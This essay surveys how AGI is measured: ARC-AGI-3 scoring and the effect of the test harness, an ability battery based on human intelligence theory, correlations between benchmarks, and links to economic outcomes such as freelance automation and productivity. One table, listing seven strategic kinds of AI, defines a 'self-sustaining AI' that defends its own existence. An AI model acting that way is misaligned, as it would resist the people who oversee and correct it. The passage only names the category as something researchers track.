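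Published accounts of the baseline disagree because ARC Prize changed it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the original rule, which used the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize found that one unlucky early choice could leave a player unable to match that baseline, however well they played afterwards. According to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, it switched to the median player on each level and raised the score limit per level from 100 to 115 percent. Together the changes added about half a percentage point to scores. Under the current rule, set out in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the median covers only players who finished the level. When their number is even, the baseline is the slower of the middle two, so if four people finish, the third-fastest sets it.

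The baseline excludes players who gave up, and in one public game only 2 of 12 players finished. A system that scores 100 percent has therefore matched the typical successful player, who may play much better than the typical person. Researchers at OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

momom2, a pseudonymous online critic, accuses ARC Prize of designing the metric to guarantee high human scores and punish anything below human efficiency, and calls it close to a pass-or-fail test. The first charge has some force. The launch announcement set "100 percent" for people beside "below 1 percent" for machines, but the human figure meant that at least two people had finished every game, while the machine figure was an efficiency score. The second charge looks weaker in hindsight, because several models have since scored between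 10 and 75 percent.

### The scores of 2026

At the launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, with 0.50 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores that spring for two newer models, 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7, and describes what went wrong in 160 replays. Most often, a model identified what a key did but never worked out the key's role in the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but not that it should turn the container to copy a target pattern. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for Breakout. Opus 4.7 also won the first level of a game in 37 actions with a false theory of what clicking did, then kept that theory and failed the next level.

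The scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these steps:

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 (Astra) | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 17 November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

By mid-November, models from Google and Anthropic had also passed 97 percent. Smaller models scored far lower. Claude Haiku 5.5 got 2.82 percent in October, and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, got 2.55 percent in November. Inkling 2 Small had scored 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, so a high score on the old puzzles does not guarantee one on the new games.

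One reason may be that the models had practised on similar puzzles, as ARC Prize suspected with the older tests. A company can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used the puzzles' own number code for colours, in which 3 stands for green, although the instructions never mentioned it. ARC Prize made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones so that such practice would help less, but nobody has ruled out that it contributed to the later scores.

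GPT-5.6 proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but scored only 7.8 percent on two-dimensional puzzle games. This puzzled researchers at OpenAI in July. The two results are compatible under Chollet's definition, because extensive training in mathematics may add a great deal of mathematical skill and very little ability to learn an unfamiliar game.

Astra showed the reverse pattern, with a very large gain in learning new games but no gain on one broad index of skills. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a report in the Portuguese technology press, compares two general rankings. Epoch AI's ranking, which combines more than fifty benchmarks, put Astra clearly first. But Artificial Analysis, which tests knowledge, coding and reading comprehension, gave it 61 points, the same as GPT-5.6.

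Astra also played efficiently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one of its test set-ups the model took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The model kept notes in its own compact algebraic shorthand, recording where objects were, how they behaved and which moves to make next. Once the leading models understood a game, they generally played it within the human range, although ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people even when they could finish a game.

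### One model, two scores

The jump from 7.8 to 99.95 percent overstates the model's improvement, because the test setup also changed. A harness is the software around a model during a test, and it determines what the model can remember and which tools it has. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter, which ARC Prize added for Astra, uses the company's own memory features, which keep the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next and summarise long histories (compaction).

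OpenAI had complained about the official harness weeks earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The higher score was still below OpenAI's 48 percent estimate for human testers. The original low score had come partly from the harness and partly from the model.

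ARC Prize then ran Astra both ways on its semi-private games, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts (costs are rounded to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
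| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The Provider Adapter was better and cheaper in every row. With no extra reasoning, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9 percent for Astra with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 mixes the two harnesses. Under the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a remarkable gain for eight weeks. Constantin's headline gives the harness too much credit, since the same kind of memory had taken GPT-5.6 only to 38.3 percent on the easier public games.

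ARC Prize reports both figures because they measure different things. The Standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter is closer to how people use the model, since ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also keep reasoning and compact long histories. The adapter result is therefore more relevant to forecasting practical effects. It is also arguably the fairer comparison with people, who could remember their own thoughts while they played. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs confirmed the effect.

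A general memory feature is different from a harness built for particular games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a Duke University harness that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game and left it at 0 on another. In August 2026 an NVIDIA system completed all 25 public games (Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). ARC Prize does not count results on the public games as evidence about AGI, because developers can study those games in advance. Its staff still think better harnesses will automate more work and have economic value, even where they don't bring AGI closer.

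An action count also leaves out cost. Across the 55 games in the semi-private set, Astra's 99.9 percent run cost about $340 a game, and its best Standard run about $475. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before small bonuses. Astra needed about half as many actions as the baseline, but it cost more than twenty-five times as much as a person's attempt. Prices for a given level of AI performance may fall, and few paid jobs resemble these games, but a system can score 100 percent on learning efficiency and still cost more than human labour.

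### Whether Astra is AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. Astra did so on the test that ARC Prize built to measure it, but ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. Its staff had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. They also pointed out that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complicated and open-ended. They did call Astra's result a major milestone and a step change in what leading models can do.

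Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, reached a similar verdict in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He was impressed that the model built symbolic descriptions of the games, but did not know how robust that ability was. He expected the model to have many problems on open-ended tasks and to do best in fields where a computer can verify the answer. If he is right, a near-perfect score would predict success in roughly the same kinds of work that ARC Prize already considered easy to automate by training.

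Chollet did treat the result as evidence about timing. According to Pixel Magazine, he said that progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought his AGI forecast forward. But ARC Prize describes its series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people, calls that gap a moving target, and is already planning tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. Replacing a test that models have mastered is sensible for research, but it means that full marks on the current version would not fulfill a forecast of "AGI according to ARC Prize".

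By contrast, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the 99.9 percent score on ARC-AGI-3 among the model's achievements, and its opening summary does not mention the Standard harness.

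OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to the definition that ARC Prize rejects as a measure of intelligence, so Brockman and ARC Prize could both be right about Astra. An ARC-AGI-3 score is little evidence of whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition, since the games contain no economically valuable work. Other launch results were more relevant. Franzen reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on a test of operating ordinary computer software, against 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6, and took about half the time per task. That improvement would be useful to an employer, but it is far smaller than the rise on the games. In October 2026 the business news site EconoTimes noted that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of tasks from paid occupations.

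## What an ability-battery score rewards

An ability battery covers far more than learning unfamiliar games. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the abstract reasoning that Chollet's puzzles test as part of one of their ten abilities, so Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 could account for at most ten points out of a hundred. The other nine abilities include reading, hearing and remembering what happened yesterday. The battery also has an argument in its favor that the puzzles lack, which is that intelligence test scores predict, to some extent, how well people do their jobs, and one might hope that a similar battery would do the same for machines.

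### Ten abilities, ten points each

The battery follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed over about a century by giving people many different tests and analysing which results rise and fall together. General intelligence is at the top of the theory's hierarchy, with broad abilities such as reasoning below it and dozens of narrow ones, such as induction, at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the battery with a version of the theory that has 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities because they want to measure a mind regardless of its sensors or limbs.

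Hendrycks and colleagues divide the ten points for each ability among smaller tasks. A model can earn both points for science with top marks on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take, in any two of physics, chemistry and biology. For writing, a mark of 4 out of 6 on the essays in the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, is enough for three points. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models:

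| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
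| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a novel that the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, without inventing facts when asked about history | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

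GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Mathematics and reasoning accounted for 13 of those points, and sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked, accounted for 10. GPT-5's scores are very uneven, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but none for storing new memories, such as yesterday's conversation, which GPT-4 also could not do.

The scores involve some judgement because Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks rather than supply a fixed set of questions, and they expect different graders to reach somewhat different totals. Anyone could score a newer model, but there seems to be no published total for a model released in 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which appeared that November, used the 2025 figures.

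In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 percent was unlikely within a year. In the 2026 commentary *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to outscore GPT-5, especially on memory, if it ran in software that let it act as an agent, but doubted that it would get full marks on every ability. Nobody can check either prediction without newer totals. The 57 percent score comes from a model that is more than a year old, so it does not show the current state of AI.

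### Three imaginary systems

Hendrycks and colleagues warn about an amnesiac system that would score 90 percent by being perfect at everything except long-term memory storage. As a bookkeeper, it would know accounting thoroughly, but each morning someone would have to explain the clients and the exceptions agreed on last week again. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts.

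Adding up ability scores does not reflect how one missing ability can cripple a system. A system with 90 percent of every ability scores 90, the same as a system with nine full abilities and no lasting memory. Multiplying the abilities instead would give the first system about 35 percent and the second zero. Zero is too harsh, since a system without lasting memory could still do an enormous number of short jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their total can mislead and recommend publishing the whole ability profile with it.

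Developers already work around missing memory by giving a model a search tool or a very long text to reread each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and eventually fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. But an employer would care only whether the workaround did the job. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply once it could use OpenAI's memory features. A puzzle game is much simpler than a year of bookkeeping, but the result suggests that a system with poor memory of its own could be anything from a hindrance to a great help, depending on its harness.

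A system that cannot see or hear would lose the 20 points for visual and auditory processing, even if it were better at mathematics than anyone alive. It would also lose eight of the ten points for working memory, because those tasks require images or sound. That leaves a maximum score of about 72, and a few other tasks, such as recalling the plot of a film, would lower it a little further.

The system earns ten points for mathematics, the same as GPT-5. Ten is the maximum, so GPT-5.6 could not have scored higher, even though it proved the cycle double cover conjecture. Yet the system, which is blind but excels at mathematics, might matter far more to the world than one with a higher total. Karnofsky's example of a transformative AI that speeds up science would need little sight and no hearing.

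The same ceiling applies to every ability, so a third system that far surpasses an educated adult at everything scores 100 percent, the same as a system that only matches one. This makes sense if the aim is to mark when a machine reaches the human level. It is less helpful for forecasting effects on jobs because, as Todd remarks, employers hire people who specialise in the work. A hospital that needs a radiologist will not hire a well-educated adult without specialist training, although a system that learned as well as an educated adult might be able to train for the job.

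The caps also hide gaps within an ability. A model that passes physics and chemistry gets both science points even if it knows no biology, so full marks for science are no evidence that it could help cure or create a disease.

The weights are also far from what an employer would choose. Planning a sequence of actions is worth one point, the same as drawing many circles quickly with a mouse. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to encourage breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

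The weights also limit what anyone can infer from a total. A system that scores 95 must have at least five out of ten on each ability, since it lost only five points overall. At 90 or below, it might have zero on one of them. Only a total above 99 rules out a complete inability to plan. As with the universal measure, the guarantee covers only systems near the top of the scale, well above GPT-5's 57 percent.

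### Seven kinds of AI

Hendrycks and colleagues write that their definition concerns "human-level AI" rather than economy-level AI, and they do not offer their score as a forecast of automation. They test what well-educated people can often do, and leave it to other researchers to test the specialised know-how that earns money.

They also list seven kinds of AI that matter strategically, including the Pandemic AI and Cyberwarfare AI already described. AGI is fourth on the list, and some of the others could arrive before or after it. The last column of the table below compares each definition with the battery's tasks.

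| Kind of AI | What it can do | What a full score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Engineer and produce a new pathogen that could cause a pandemic | Specialist biology and laboratory skill |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Design and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure | Hacking |
| Self-sustaining AI | Operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence | Acting without supervision for long periods |
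| AGI | Match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Nothing, since the battery defines it |
| Recursive AI | Conduct all of AI research and development without people, and so create much better AI | Original research |
| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed people in virtually every domain | Any ability beyond an educated adult's |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people | Cost and physical work |

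Superintelligence is very unlikely to come before AGI, because a system that far exceeds people at almost everything would meet nearly all of the battery's requirements. Replacement AI would probably also come late, since it must do physical work as well. Pandemic and cyberwarfare AI could easily come before AGI, and so could recursive AI, because automating AI R&D might require little sight or hearing.

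Aguilera Briones praises the battery for its long scientific pedigree and for specifying which people it compares machines with. But the definition leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough. This matters most for self-sustaining AI, because a system might answer every question in the battery correctly and still be unable to run a small business for a month.

### How well test scores predict people's work

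None of this rules out an indirect connection. An IQ test doesn't test plumbing or nursing, yet it helps predict who will be a good plumber or nurse. Psychologists express the strength of such a connection as a correlation, which is 0 if the score doesn't help predict performance and 1 if it predicts performance perfectly.

For years the standard estimate of the correlation between cognitive ability scores and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered it to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) used only data from this century and found 0.22. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in performance associated with differences in scores, which falls from about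 26 percent to 10 percent and then to 5 percent.

The first reduction came from revising a statistical correction. An employer can observe only the performance of people it has hired. If it hires only high scorers, their scores lie close together, so the test appears to predict performance less well than it would among all applicants, and researchers adjust the figure upwards. Sackett and colleagues concluded that earlier reviews had adjusted it too much, partly because many studies had tested existing staff whom employers had not selected by score. They described these flaws in 2023 as previously unnoticed. Some researchers think the revision rests on too many subjective decisions, but ability is still connected to performance even at the lowest estimate.

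SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?*, an article from the professional society for workplace psychologists, reports another result of the revision. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, may predict performance better than cognitive tests. Interviewers can ask about the job itself, which gives some reason to expect that a test of actual work would predict an AI system's usefulness better than a test of general ability.

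All these figures come from comparisons between people. A correlation of 0.31 makes it somewhat more likely that the higher scorer of two applicants will be the better worker. A score of 57 doesn't mean that a machine can do 57 percent of a job, or any of it.

### A program that passed IQ tests

In 2003 the computer scientists Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of under a thousand lines that took published IQ tests. It recognised common types of question, such as number series, and applied simple rules to them. On many of the tests it scored close to the human average of 100.

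A person with an average IQ can usually hold down a job and find the way to a new address, but the program could do neither. It is a real example of the case Chollet described, in which an engineer studies a test and supplies the intelligence. We learn little from the program's success, or from Deep Blue's at chess, except about the task itself.

This program would score poorly on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery because it could not hold a conversation, recognise a face or transcribe speech. A broad test is much harder to pass with a few tricks, but it offers less protection against a company that can afford to train a model on every type of task in a published list. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that companies sometimes inflate their results by training on questions like those in a test, and recommend that graders reword the questions.

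*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites a more recent case in which tests' validity for people did not carry over to machines. Researchers ranked language models by their results on psychological tests designed for people, and then by their behaviour on matching tasks. The rankings did not agree, and for sexism and racism they were opposite. Sexism and racism are not abilities, so this is only indirect evidence about the battery. But it illustrates why even a test that has worked on people for decades needs to be validated again for machines.

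### The common factor in AI benchmarks

However, there is good evidence that language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, even more so than people. In people, the correlation between scores on different mental tests averages about 0.45 to 0.50, and a single general factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed 591 models and 12 tests. The average correlation was 0.73, and one factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation.

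Part of this difference may come from the tests. Many contained hundreds of questions, which makes scores more reliable, and a model does not get tired or nervous. All twelve also used text and none tested spatial ability, so Ilić and Gignac avoided calling their factor "artificial general intelligence".

A general factor could arise because newer models are better at everything. Among children, height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age, but learning new words won't make a child taller. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks of different kinds. It warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

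Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect. Among 19 models with results on five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation, and for 77 percent after Krakauer subtracted the general improvement over time. Release dates therefore do not fully explain the factor. But models of the same age also differ in size and budget, and in Ilić and Gignac's data, larger models tended to score higher on the general factor.

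Krakauer also found signs that the factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 percent among four models released since September 2024, when systems began to reason at length before answering. With so few models in the later group, the drop may not be real.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations for the common factor in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on everything, so a higher test score should carry over to untested tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and companies improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But in the contingent one, companies would have to pay for each improvement separately, and a higher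 score would be little evidence of ability on tasks they had not trained for.

After removing the general factor, Epoch found a smaller pattern that its staff recognised as the profile of Anthropic's Claude models. These models were strong at acting as agents and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. Epoch counts this as slight evidence for the contingent view.

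Both worlds are compatible with a common factor that covers only the abilities benchmarks usually test. Ilić and Gignac's tests covered reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, where GPT-5 does well on the battery. None covered long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scores zero. In 2025, AI models normally read and calculated very well but could remember nothing new, a profile that in a person would almost certainly mean a brain injury. Separate evidence is needed to determine whether the common factor extends to hazardous abilities such as hacking.

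The factors found in AI scores don't match the battery's divisions either. Ilić and Gignac expected their tests to fall into four groups from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but the model they built on that assumption failed. Besides the general factor, they found only one group, which combined reading with specialised knowledge. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, a 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues found three factors and no single general one. The theory may still be useful as a checklist of abilities to test, but the evidence for its divisions comes from how human scores vary together, and AI scores vary in a different way.

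All of this research compares one benchmark with another, so it supports using some scores to predict others. The estimates for people also draw on ratings of how well those people worked.

### Profiles instead of totals

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject human ability as the standard for general intelligence. They argue that people are specialists in what evolution required of them. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, plays poorly compared with an ordinary chess program, and seems good only because other people are worse. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore call it inconsistent to define general intelligence by a human profile. They also call this definition unnecessarily narrow, because many valuable tasks are beyond any person.

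Their complaint about the word "general" matters little to a forecaster, who could call the score anything. The complaint about narrowness is more serious, and the blind mathematician illustrates it. They propose instead measuring how quickly a system learns to exceed people at important tasks. This would have the same problem as Goertzel's measure, since someone has to decide which tasks are important.

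Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also compares AI systems with people but does not give a total score. It proposes its own list of ten faculties. Some, such as perception, memory and reasoning, resemble those in the battery. Others, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), had no separate heading there. Shane Legg, who devised the universal measure with Hutter, is a co-author.

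AI systems and a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school would take the same private tests under the same conditions. Each system's score for a faculty would be the percentage of people it outperformed. A system that could not retain new information would rank near the bottom on memory and learning, and its strengths elsewhere could not hide this. The scores would distinguish a system that beat 99 percent of people at solving problems from one that beat 60 percent, but they could not distinguish a system that matched the best human mathematician from one that was far better.

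Burnell and colleagues would also test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They accept the awkward consequence that a model's measured intelligence would depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Their approach is almost the opposite of that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who are suspicious of workarounds. Testing this way is probably better for predicting practical effects, because customers use the system with its tools.

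The framework is so far a plan, illustrated with invented profiles. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They expect each faculty to matter in practice. For example, a system that cannot plan would struggle with long projects. But they write that researchers still have to demonstrate these links. To predict economic impact, they recommend testing systems on real work from start to finish.

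## Comparing the scores with economic results

Burnell and colleagues leave it to others to show that high scores lead to useful work. By late 2026, researchers can begin to test this, because several models have both an intelligence score and results on tests built from paid jobs, and economists have started looking for AI's effects in national statistics.

### How to run the check

Scores can be compared only with economic outcomes that could already have changed. This rules out economic growth of 30 percent a year, which has never happened. A new model can complete a freelance project on the day it is released. It might save its users time within weeks and raise a company's revenue after a year or so. National productivity would rise only after many companies had changed how they work.

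Anyone comparing the scores with economic results should therefore allow for a delay between the two and fix its length in advance. Otherwise, a forecaster can explain away any disappointing figure by extending the deadline, and the claim that the score predicts economic results can never be proved wrong. Past delays have varied widely. Coding agents found a large market within about a year of the first reasoning models, while factories took decades to profit from electricity.

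Newer models are better at almost everything, so besides comparing models over time, it helps to compare models released around the same time. If the one with the higher intelligence score also does more paid work, the score contains some information beyond the release date.

### Tests built from paid work

The closest thing to an immediate economic outcome is a test built from paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), built for OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In October 2025 the best models were approaching the experts in quality, and their results had been improving roughly linearly over time.

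In the same month, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported almost the opposite result in *Remote Labor Index*. They collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, each with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects include architecture, video, product design and data analysis, and the median one took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human graders compared the AI's version with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best AI agent's automation rate, the share of its projects that passed, was 2.5 percent.

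Mazeika and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of work. They describe GDPval's tasks as common to many professions, such as writing, searching the web and administration, where models were already strong. Freelance clients want much more design, audio and video work. They also want a finished project, so a good floor plan doesn't help a client if the bathroom drawings are wrong.

GPT-5, which scored 57 percent on the ability battery, completed four of the 240 freelance projects (1.7 percent), according to the United Nations University article *Beyond the Hype*. Dan Hendrycks helped create both tests, and his colleagues on the index point out that the tests have different standards, with the battery representing one well-educated person and the index a whole market of specialists.

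Scores on the index have since risen quickly. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites newer figures that Anthropic published in November: 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, about 21.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's Astra. Three models have scores on both the index and ARC-AGI-3.

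| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Remote Labor Index | Projects completed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 6.3% | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% | 20.8% | 50 |

The model that passed the learning-efficiency test is clearly the best of the three at freelance work, which is some evidence that the score predicts economic results. But between GPT-5.5 and Astra, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose more than two hundredfold, while the number of completed projects rose a little more than threefold. Learning efficiency doesn't explain why Fable 5.2 completed 99 projects, twice as many as Astra. Anthropic also had a model above 97 percent on ARC-AGI-3 by mid-November, so the scores differed too little to explain the gap.

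Some of the rise on the index comes from the harness. For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a computer with more than thirty professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would. It also allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. A professional typically charged $200, so even a successful project might save a client little.

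Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and Astra, met 65 percent of the marking criteria on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with six models, including the successor to the first model to pass ARC-AGI-3. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead its capability ranking.

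Even a perfect score on such tests would not show that an AI could do every kind of paid work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the index, GDPval and a similar test. They expected progress on all three to go with real usefulness, but noted that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Mazeika and colleagues had to leave out projects that involve dealing with people or waiting weeks for a result, which many freelance clients need.

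### Workers, companies and customers

The cleanest evidence would come from an experiment that gave similar workers models with different scores and measured how much each group got done. A related study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), collected more than 60,000 judgements from experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 written tasks from a government catalogue of American jobs. It found little sign of "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly masters a narrow group of tasks. Performance was instead improving gradually across a broad range of work.

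The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 percent to nearly 100 percent within six months. If AI improves gradually at the tasks in ordinary jobs, a forecaster who expected equally sudden progress in offices would expect far too much, too soon.

Workers report saving time with AI. Bove (2026) summarizes several studies in the Fortune article *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*. The London School of Economics found that employees in some professions could save up to a working day a week. But a study of 200 employees at an American technology company, published by Harvard Business Review, found that people who saved time with AI often filled it with other tasks and ended up working longer.

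Companies' own reports of gains from AI are harder to interpret. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed about 750 executives and published the results in March 2026. Most of the gains they perceived appeared only partly, or not at all, in measures such as revenue, and the bank's researchers attributed the difference to delay. They may be right, but executives who have paid for AI also have a reason to overestimate its benefits, and a survey cannot distinguish delayed gains from overestimated ones.

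According to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*, the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026, or about 0.06 percent of the American labour force. The true figure could be higher, since some companies will not name AI as the cause, or lower, since others may blame AI to avoid admitting to weak sales.

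Demand has shifted on Upwork, the market that supplied most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, finds that clients ask for new combinations of skills, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Although AI can complete some freelance projects alone, projects that use it have so far involved more paid work. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but Upwork's records are better evidence of what clients pay for than any test.

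People have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the technology reached about 53 percent of the population within three years. It values the benefit to American consumers, beyond what they pay, at $172 billion a year. Output statistics mostly miss this benefit, but including all of it would add little more than half a percent to American output.

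### The productivity figures

*America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4 percent a year since 2022. This increase alone does not show that AI scores predict growth.

But output per hour can also rise because employers cut hours. Economists therefore look at total factor productivity, the growth in output left after subtracting the contributions of extra work and extra capital, such as machines and buildings. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version that also removes the effect of working the same people and machines harder. Over the year to the first quarter of 2026, this adjusted measure grew by 0.07 percent, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5 percent.

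CSIS also compared industries, which is close to the test a forecaster needs. If AI were behind the productivity gains, the industries most exposed to it should have gained most. CSIS tried six measures of exposure, one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries had cut hours since 2022 or where productivity had accelerated by 2024. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept on during the pandemic did predict the cuts, and CSIS concludes that employers were letting those workers go.

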